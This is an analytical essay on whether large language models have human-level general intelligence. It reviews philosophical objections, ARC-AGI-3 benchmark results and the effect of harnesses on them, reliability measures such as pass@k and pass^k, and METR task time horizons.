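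The 2025 study is good evidence for the lowest tier, adequate conversation, but would be poor evidence for anything higher. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that the whole case comes down to the Turing test, but this overlooks the expert tier, which includes correct olympiad proofs that a model couldn't produce just by being charming in conversation.

### Whether people have general intelligence

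Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, and they set aside the contrary view, which Alison Gopnik holds, as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thought this was the important step in the argument. Chen and colleagues also suppose that Turing would have agreed with them, but Easwaran isn't convinced. Turing showed that a single universal machine can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can, given a description of that machine. However, the universal machine usually runs much more slowly than the one it imitates, and acting intelligently partly means acting in time. So universality in computation doesn't obviously carry over to intelligence.

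Psychologists have argued about general intelligence for over a century, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have largely ignored that literature. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog reply, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities. On that view, the answer to the comment's question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

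The argument can still hold despite all this because Chen also states its conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." If general intelligence doesn't exist, the claim becomes that models have whatever people have instead. That version is harder to support. If people have a mix of abilities, researchers have to compare models with people on each one. Conversation and expert problem solving are only two of them, and testing those doesn't show, for example, whether a model can remember what a user said the day before.

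### A definition that moves

The comment begins from a common definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It later responds to the objection that models have no bodies by calling it anthropocentric and saying that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that this response conflicts with the opening definition, which is itself anthropocentric because it measures a system by human tasks. A disembodied alien might be very intelligent and still fail that definition, because people have abilities, such as controlling their movements, that the alien lacks.

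Chen and colleagues could answer that moving isn't a cognitive task, but then the dispute would be about what "cognitive" means. Feser thinks the word makes the definition circular anyway, because a cognitive task usually means one that requires intelligence. The circularity is the lesser problem, because an examiner could decide what to test from a list of domains, such as mathematics and practical reasoning, without using the word.

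Story's objection is more serious, and it holds up. The comment relies on two different standards. Its headline depends on a human standard, which requires a model to do nearly all human tasks, including any that involve learning from experience or dealing with physical things. Its replies to critics depend on a looser standard that accepts any broad intelligence. The alien and the model can both meet the looser standard, but meeting it doesn't show that either has "human-level" intelligence.

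Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it. The stability is doubtful, since Gubrud's 1997 definition compared machines with the human brain, OpenAI's charter refers to paid work, and Legg and Hutter's measure sets no threshold. But many of the older accounts do include robustness in new conditions, and a gold medal is weak evidence of it.

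### Autonomy and the Oracle of Delphi

Current models rarely start a task on their own, and even coding agents normally wait for somebody to assign them one. Chen and colleagues accept this but argue that intelligence doesn't depend on autonomy. They compare a model with an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately, but only when asked. They say such an oracle would be intelligent even if it never set itself a goal. They do think autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

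Will Conner, writing on Daily Nous as a self-described non-expert, thought that this reply barely touched the objection. As he put it, the objection is that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer its knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. On this view, LLMs aren't generally intelligent because they don't form goals. Conner also noted that the comment's disembodied alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Similarly, the Oracle may persuade us that intelligence is possible without goals, but general intelligence might require more.

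A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argued that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so something has to work out what is worth doing. If the user does that, the general intelligence belongs to the user. Another commenter replied that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end, and suggested that they may lack longer-lasting goals because companies want predictable products.

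Both commenters have a point, because they mean different things by "goal". An accountant whose employer assigns her a company to audit hasn't chosen her final goal, but she still decides which accounts look suspicious and what to examine next. No one thinks she is less intelligent because her employer chose the goal. In Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, the goal is also given. Requiring models to choose their own final goals is therefore too strict.

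The accountant can also work out what to do over weeks without further questions, and it is fair to require this of general intelligence. The Oracle example doesn't address this requirement, because the Oracle answers one question at a time and somebody else decides what to ask. This part of the autonomy objection therefore holds until models pass tests of long, loosely specified work. The Oracle would also not qualify as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy.

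### Bodies and Stephen Hawking

Chen and colleagues answer the embodiment objection by arguing that people apply it only to AI. People would call an alien that spoke to them only by radio intelligent, and also a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, with no loss of intelligence.

Conner replied that hardly anyone believes intelligence requires a human body. Many people who stress embodiment would call some molluscs intelligent. They think a body provides feedback by letting an animal act, see what happens and adjust. Hawking had that feedback all his life, along with goals of his own, so he is a poor stand-in for a brain in a vat.

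Hawking's history weakens the example further, because he grew up with full use of his body and fell ill at about 21. His case shows that someone can keep a powerful mind after losing nearly all movement, but it can't show that a mind could develop without ever having moved or touched anything, as a model trained on text would have to.

Some, but not all, of what people learn through their bodies reaches a model through what they write. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives an example from law, where judges sometimes decide cases for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions. A model trained on the opinions has no access to those reasons. He says legal researchers have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. A reader objected that this is ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant student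 who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake.

The objection therefore fails if it means that anything intelligent must have a body, but what a system can learn from records alone is still an open question. Agents complicate the objection too, because a coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again gets the kind of feedback Conner asked for, although from a computer rather than the physical world. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) also argue, in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, that human intelligence is social and collective as well as embodied. Comparing a model with one person sitting an exam leaves most of that out for both the person and the model.

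### The look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block published a thought experiment in 1981 that raises a well-known objection to judging intelligence by behaviour. Suppose a test lasts a fixed time, so only a finite number of typed conversations fit into it. Programmers list them all and store one sensible reply to everything an interrogator could type at each point. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply. It would pass every test of that length just by looking up replies.

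The philosopher Tim Maudlin used this case against Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous. He wrote that a large enough lookup table could handle any task that works through a keyboard, but that nobody would call the table intelligent, because only its programmers were. He concluded that the ability to do what people can do cannot be what makes a system intelligent.

No one could build the table, because it would need too many entries. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an interrogator can type 10⁴⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even without the nonsensical sequences, far too many would remain. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because the example is about what the word "intelligent" means.

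The lookup table is a successful counterexample to a *definition* of intelligence as behaviour. But Chen and colleagues need only claim that behaviour is good *evidence* of intelligence, and good evidence can have conceivable exceptions. The table would have to be so large that nobody will ever encounter a system that works that way, and LLMs certainly don't. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, while even a trillion weights is only 10¹², so a model must compute most of its answers by a far more compact method. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being bigger than the universe, but this assumes the disputed point that LLMs are unintelligent.

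### How a thing was made

Maudlin's other argument, which doesn't depend on the table, is that we can draw different conclusions from a person's fluent answer and a computer's without being biased, given what we know about how engineers built the computer. He compares this to a shopper who can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learns that people have been filling the shops with good imitations, a glance is no longer enough, because her background knowledge has changed even though the apple looks the same.

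Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows what this does to the comment's argument:

odds after = odds before × P(behaviour | intelligent) / P(behaviour | not intelligent)

The fraction compares how probable the behaviour is in each case. For example, a student who doesn't know the subject would almost never produce a perfect exam paper, so the fraction is large and the paper is strong evidence of knowledge. But if the student saw the answers the night before, they would be almost as likely to produce a perfect paper without knowing the subject as with knowing it. The fraction is then close to 1, and the paper is very weak evidence.

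A model's training text includes vast numbers of conversations, essays and worked solutions, so fluent conversation is much weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, goes further and calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. This criticism holds for conversation in a human style, which developers deliberately train for, but it applies less to olympiad problems, which are new each year. The expert tier therefore withstands Maudlin's argument better than the Turing-test tier, though training on similar problems still makes success at the expert tier somewhat weaker evidence of intelligence.

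Quattrociocchi and colleagues had people and models rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but people and models judged in different ways. Where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to give a confident verdict. The experiment is a good argument for looking beyond final answers, but a weaker one against inferring intelligence from behaviour, since the researchers found the difference by observing more behaviour.

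Feser thinks no amount of observation would help settle whether computers are intelligent. We know that a stage magician only simulates magic, because we know what kind of methods magicians use. In the same way, he says, we know that computers only simulate intelligence, because they process symbols by their physical form and never by their meaning. He regards this as a conceptual point that doesn't compete with other explanations of the evidence.

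The analogy with stage magic works for some tasks and not for others. It fails for coding, because a magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, while a model can write a program that actually runs. Salvaggio, himself a sceptic, concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. He contrasts this with writing about police brutality, where readers want to hear from someone who has experienced it. Whether a model understands the meaning of the symbols it handles is a serious question, but Feser assumes that it doesn't, so his argument can't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

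### Equal standards

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues against treating people and models as two black boxes to be compared by their outputs, because only the human mind is a black box. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, he says, so we have no rival explanation to intelligence. But we do know that an LLM works by predicting tokens through statistical optimisation, and in his view this explains its behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. He says that establishing AGI would therefore require evidence that this known mechanism cannot fully explain what the system does.

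No machine could meet that condition, because a computer's mechanism fully accounts for whatever it does. The rule would therefore exclude AGI in advance, which Vannacci says he doesn't want to do. It would also imply that people lack intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of nerve cells. Nobody would accept that conclusion, because the neuroscientists would have explained how human intelligence works. Researchers can also know how a network was trained without knowing what it learned. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

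Vannacci is right, though, that the two cases differ, and the difference affects how much we can conclude from a few tests. Chen and colleagues say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for models. This is true, but weak evidence is enough for a person because we already know so much about people. Someone who can chat for five minutes can almost certainly also remember the chat tomorrow, find the way home and learn a simple card game, because these abilities nearly always occur together in people.

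Models are often strong in some abilities and weak in others, as GPT-5's uneven scores on the ten abilities show. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, which they call "strange intelligence". If they are right, an expert-level result in one domain is much weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than about a person's.

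A model could lack some abilities and still be generally intelligent. David Duffy observed on Daily Nous that models resemble people with neurological deficits, such as patients who can't form new memories, and we don't deny that those patients have general intelligence. But doctors discover such a deficit by testing for it, and they also test the patient's remaining abilities. The comment's fifth premise fails in this respect, because a model should be tested on abilities that nobody bothers to check in an adult who can hold a conversation, though it shouldn't have to score higher than a person would.

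## General capacity without general intelligence

Many critics of Chen and colleagues accept that current models have general capacity, meaning that they can complete many tasks in many domains. But they deny that this makes the models generally intelligent, because they think the models lack something that a general intelligence must have.

Researchers disagree about what large language models are missing. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, thinks it is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Alison Gopnik, Henry Farrell and colleagues argue that models pass on what people have already found out. Others point out that a model's weights are frozen, so it can't learn on the job as a new employee does.

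### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data, or write it into the program themselves. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty. The terms have these meanings:

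- The scope is the range of tasks on which someone compares systems.
- Priors are what a system brings to a task before it starts learning, whether from evolution or from a programmer.
- Experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that experience, so that the system has to work out something new.

Without its weights and technical details, the formula is roughly

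intelligence ≈ average over the scope of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a card game, one after 10 hands and the other after 10,000. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards success wherever it comes from. Chollet's divides success by the knowledge and experience needed to achieve it, so the faster learner scores higher. The full version of Chollet's measure also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it can't be calculated exactly.

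LLMs do badly by this standard because they learn from trillions of tokens. Counting that training as a prior, comparable to human evolution, wouldn't help them much, since priors and experience are both in the denominator.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies the idea to models that reason step by step. It argues that they can automate a field only if their training covered it well and the answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning isn't limited by knowledge of the field. This overstates the difference, since even a brilliant lawyer can't perform heart surgery by reasoning alone. But she could learn a new card game in ten minutes, and Chollet wants to know whether a model could too.

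Chen and colleagues reply that slow learning doesn't make the resulting skill inferior. This is true of any one skill. Passengers have no reason to care how many hours a pilot practised once she can land safely in a crosswind. The reply is less convincing for general intelligence, which has to cope with tasks that nobody prepared it for. If a firm changes its accounting rules on Monday, an assistant that needs 10,000 examples to learn them is no use on Tuesday, however good it would eventually become.

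### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans set out a different view in *Science* in 2025. They compared large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though nobody considers the price intelligent. On this view, an LLM is a new way of organising and passing on human knowledge, and it is a mistake to see it as an agent with a mind.

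Gopnik contrasts passing on knowledge with discovering it, which young children do by trying things out. With Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she asked children, adults and models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base. Children and adults mostly chose the teapot, while most of the 2023 models chose it less often. Those models are now old, and the question tests only one kind of invention.

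The cultural-technology view explains why models have such wide knowledge. People have written about nearly everything, so a model trained on their writing can help with nearly everything. But a technology can also be intelligent, so calling models a cultural technology doesn't show that they lack general intelligence. That conclusion requires the stronger claim that models *only* pass on what people know, which would be false if a model could discover rules that nobody had written down for it.

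### "It only predicts the next token"

A shorter, non-experimental argument for the middle position is that developers train LLMs to predict the next token, so LLMs only predict tokens, and predicting tokens isn't intelligence.

This conflates the training objective, the learned mechanism and the resulting ability. The objective is the penalty that training reduces, the mechanism is the computation the trained weights perform, and the ability is what the system can do. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round to zero. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on others. After much more training, it developed a general method that worked on sums it had never seen. The mechanism and the ability changed, although the objective stayed the same.

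Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise the dismissal of language models as "just" text predictors. They call this "Justaism", a term from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They reply that one could equally call people "just next-child producers", because evolution selected us for leaving descendants. Evolution still produced brains that do mathematics, so a simple objective can produce a complicated system. They admit the comparison is imperfect because our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than online text. They add that some leading theories of the brain also treat prediction as basic, and that predicting text is only the first stage of most current models' training.

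Hussain and colleagues also discuss the claim that an LLM is "just a machine". The claim follows if cognition is defined as something only humans have, but that definition would also exclude animals. A more moderate version is that attributing cognition to an LLM requires very strong evidence, because people readily see thought in simple programs such as ELIZA. Hussain and colleagues answer that people also have the opposite bias, and often prefer a human adviser to an algorithm that does the job equally well.

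Their rebuttal shows only that the short argument is invalid. They say they make no positive case for LLM cognition, and they exempt critics who identify a specific deficit or who argue that form cannot supply meaning. The charge also doesn't apply to Chollet and Gopnik, because each names the ability they say models lack.

The training objective can still affect what a model does well. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding task was the same. One would expect this difference in a system trained to predict text, but only testing could reveal it.

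### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether a model can learn something new. It consists of 135 small computer games. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration and keeps 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

At each turn, the agent receives one or more 64-by-64 grids, with each cell in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The designers tell it in the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. They avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go". They assumed only that players understand the basics of objects, shapes and simple physics, and know that some things pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules the player has already discovered.

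The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions, and h, the human baseline, is the median number among people who completed the level on their first attempt. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* ends a run on a level at about five times the baseline, when finishing would earn only 4 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero, and the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. The maximum for one level is 115 per cent, which limits how much a lucky shortcut can raise the total, and the total can't exceed 100 per cent.

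Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can reason for any length of time between them. The number of moves roughly measures what Chollet calls "experience", because an agent that needs fewer moves has learned from less contact with the game.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The paper's April revision, which used slightly more lenient scoring, gives the best launch result as 0.50 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next models did no better, with ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reporting 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. Then GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and in July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6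 Sol*. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same kind of basic harness.

### Why the harness matters

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor scores on simple puzzle games to two features of the benchmark's official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest part. The model could see a list of its recent moves with brief notes, but had to work out the game again on every move.

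OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which condenses a long history into a summary. With the same weights, the model scored 38.3 per cent on the 25 public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and produced about a sixth as many tokens.

The foundation then tested Astra both ways on private games. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives some results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with OpenAI's own results for the earlier model.

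| Model and reasoning effort | Games | Basic harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's two famous scores therefore come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, the harness made a difference of about 36 points. The harness mattered more than the effort setting, since Astra did far better with the adapter and effort set to "none" than without the adapter at maximum effort.

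Many headlines compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this mixes scores from the two harnesses, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7. OpenAI's 38.3 per cent also isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2, because OpenAI used the easier public games.

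A harness can do some of a model's work for it. A team at Duke University built one after seeing three of the games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without it. The harness contained a strategy that suited some games, so the results partly reflected the team's ingenuity.

The Provider Adapter is different because OpenAI's settings weren't made for these games. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, if the tester reports both the settings and the cost.

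The adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness gives every model the same conditions, so it is better for comparing different companies' models, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. Astra's 62.7 per cent is impressive on those terms. It wrote itself notes in an algebraic shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order.

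### How people can score both 100 and 48 per cent

The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that for every game, at least two people out of about ten finished all its levels at the first attempt. But ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and its figures add up to 145 complete solutions, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another.

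OpenAI used the published logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48 per cent under the formula used for the models. Testers who gave up lost the points for the remaining levels, and those who finished slowly lost points because of the squaring. The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so a player has to match the median successful player on every level to be sure of 100 per cent.

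A forum user, momom2, objected that this scoring guarantees a high human result and penalises anything below it. The complaint is fair about the slogan "humans score 100 per cent", which suggests that an ordinary person would. The foundation also dropped or revised candidate games that too few people could solve, so all the benchmark's games suit people to some degree. But the scoring can't explain the gap in March, when models scored below 1 per cent and the average tester scored about 48. By September, Astra had beaten even the baseline of successful players. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

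### How Astra's result bears on learning

The result contradicts the strong form of the cultural-technology view, which holds that models only pass on what people know. Nobody gave Astra the rules of the private games, so it had to find them by acting and watching what happened. The weaker claim, that most of a model's usefulness comes from human writing, could still be true.

The result also weakens Chollet's case against current models, though less than the action counts suggest. His definition of intelligence accounts for the knowledge and training a system brings to a task, but the benchmark counts only moves within the game. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, the private ones would be less novel than they look. The foundation saw signs of this problem on an earlier ARC benchmark, when Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours although the prompt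 hadn't mentioned it.

Opus 5's results are another reason for caution about ARC-AGI-3 scores. Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, and The Decoder contrasts its leap there with a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 identified the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what training data Anthropic used. The same comparison for Astra would help to show how much of its performance comes from fast learning and how much from long practice.

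People have practised too. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. They analysed 144 successful human runs and 119 successful runs by models with specially designed harnesses. One person took an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario, and a model compared one game to peg solitaire.

| | People | Models with harnesses |
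|---|---|---|
| Runs with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Runs with a rough description of a rule, without exact details | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking moves made without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Average actions from a rule's first effect to its recognition | 90.8 | 24.4 |
| Wrong conclusions about rules later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |

People more often tried something just to see what would happen, and they often needed only a vague idea, such as that an enemy follows the player. Models more often wrote down exact distances and timings. People and models each corrected about three-quarters of their recorded mistakes about the rules.

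The models' apparent speed calls for some caution. Liu and colleagues told people to explain their thoughts in detail without worrying about time, and a player can understand a rule long before mentioning it. An LLM also made most of the annotations, although the researchers checked 100 of its recognition labels and judged 97 correct. And the figures leave out failed runs, so they describe only how people and models learn when they succeed.

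ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation. But the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games cover a small part of that. Each has fixed rules, a definite goal and a limited set of moves, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Running a shop or raising a child has none of these features. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it said a top score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard when it declined to call Astra an AGI. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI systems can improve themselves.

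### Learning after deployment

Astra learned the games without any change to its weights, keeping everything it found out in its context window. Frozen weights therefore don't prevent all learning, and the objection to them must be about learning that lasts.

In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes better instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn the saxophone like this, however good the instructions. Patel thought that human employees are valuable largely because they build up context, study their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work, and that models had no good way to do the same.

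Saved notes answer part of this objection, at least for simple facts such as which clients want invoices in euros. They work less well for know-how that is hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of what her readers will find funny. They also take up limited space in the context window, and a summary loses details that may matter later.

Researchers already change models' weights after training in experiments. In test-time training, a program briefly trains the model on a puzzle's few examples before the model answers. That method scored 53.5 per cent on private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the foundation's 2024 competition. It helps a model adapt to one puzzle, which is still far from building up experience over months.

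In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried to make more lasting changes to a model. The model wrote its own study material about each passage and then trained on that material. Afterwards it correctly answered 47.0 per cent of questions about the passages without seeing them again, compared with 33.5 per cent when it had trained on the passages alone. But as the updates accumulated, it got worse at answering questions about earlier passages. This is catastrophic forgetting, a long-standing problem in which new training overwrites the weights that supported an old ability. Even if a company solved this problem, safety tests done before release might no longer apply to a model that changed every day.

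How much this weakness counts against general intelligence depends on the definition. Like the patients who can't form new memories, a model with this weakness might still count as generally intelligent, but it would struggle to learn a new job. That matters a great deal under OpenAI's definition, which is about paid work. ARC-AGI-3 can't measure the weakness, because what a model learns in one game doesn't carry over to the next. A better test would give a system the same job for several months and check whether it was still making its first-week mistakes in the last week.

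## How reliable a model is when it usually succeeds

A reliable system has less need to learn from its mistakes because it makes few. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds, which differs from its ability. A gifted but erratic programmer may solve a problem on Monday and fail to solve it on Tuesday, while a less able colleague does the same few jobs correctly every day. Models tend to be erratic, partly because they choose tokens with some randomness. A successful demonstration therefore shows that a model can do a task, but is little evidence of how often it will.

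### At least once, or every time

To measure this, researchers run the same task several times and report two numbers. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed, and comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service. If a model has a chance p of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, then

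pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A programmer who can test ten versions of a program and keep one that works cares about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An airline cares about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because every customer has to get the right refund. Benchmark scores are averages of these chances over all the tasks.

Two models with the same average score can differ in how reliable they are. Suppose two models each succeed 80 per cent of the time and get five attempts at each task. If the first has an independent 80 per cent chance on every attempt, its chance of solving a task at least once (pass@5) is 99.97 per cent, and its chance of solving it all five times (pass^5) is 33 per cent. If the second always solves 80 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest, both figures are 80 per cent.

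Real models fall somewhere between the extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results from *τ-bench*'s shop tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 61 per cent of the time but succeeded in all of eight attempts at the same task only about 25 per cent of the time. If its chance of success had been 61 per cent on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2 per cent of the time. So it must have got some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time.

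Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate both numbers from n attempts with c successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If a model succeeds in three of four attempts, those attempts form six possible pairs. Both attempts succeed in three of the pairs, so pass^2 is 50 per cent. At least one attempt succeeds in all six, so pass@2 is 100 per cent.

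*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives more recent results from 507 business tasks, each attempted 20 times. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, solved 93.9 per cent of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of only 17.6 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures were 86.8 and 22.0 per cent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3 per cent, but had the second-highest pass^20, at 46.9 per cent, behind Claude Opus 5's 47.5. These pass^20 figures are somewhat high because they are calculated from each task's observed success rate, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts still counts as about a third of a pass.

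Astra therefore failed mostly on the same tasks each time. A firm could identify those tasks and give them to somebody else. With Kimi K3, the firm would need a way to check every answer, but if it had such a check, it could eventually get nearly all the work done.

A model's results can be consistent without being good. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not solve any task three times out of three. On another group, Astra's pass^3 (the share of tasks solved on all three attempts) equaled its pass@3 (the share solved at least once), so it solved each task either every time or never.

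### Twenty steps in a row

A long job gives a model many chances to go wrong. If all 20 steps of a job must succeed and errors are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is the chance of success on one step raised to the 20th power. The last column of the table assumes that a check catches four in five errors and that the model retries each of those steps once, with the same chance of success.

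| Success per step | 20 steps, no checking | 20 steps, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 79% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.6% |

An agent that gets 19 steps in 20 right would fail most 20-step jobs if it never checked and corrected its work. To complete 99 per cent of them without checking, it would need to get 99.95 per cent of steps right.

Checking helps a great deal, but less when whatever caused the error also affects the check. An agent that has misread a tax rule will probably misread it again when it reviews the return, and so will a second copy of the same model. A failing program is easier to correct because the error message comes from outside the model. Some mistakes, such as emailing the wrong client, can't be undone.

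Better recovery from mistakes seems to explain much of the recent progress on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research nonprofit METR, attributes the progress mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

### Time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success from the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of that time, which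 one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes through 80 per cent.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model works alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do.

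Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The first row below gives METR's earlier result for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, current tasks | 4.9 h | 49 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min |
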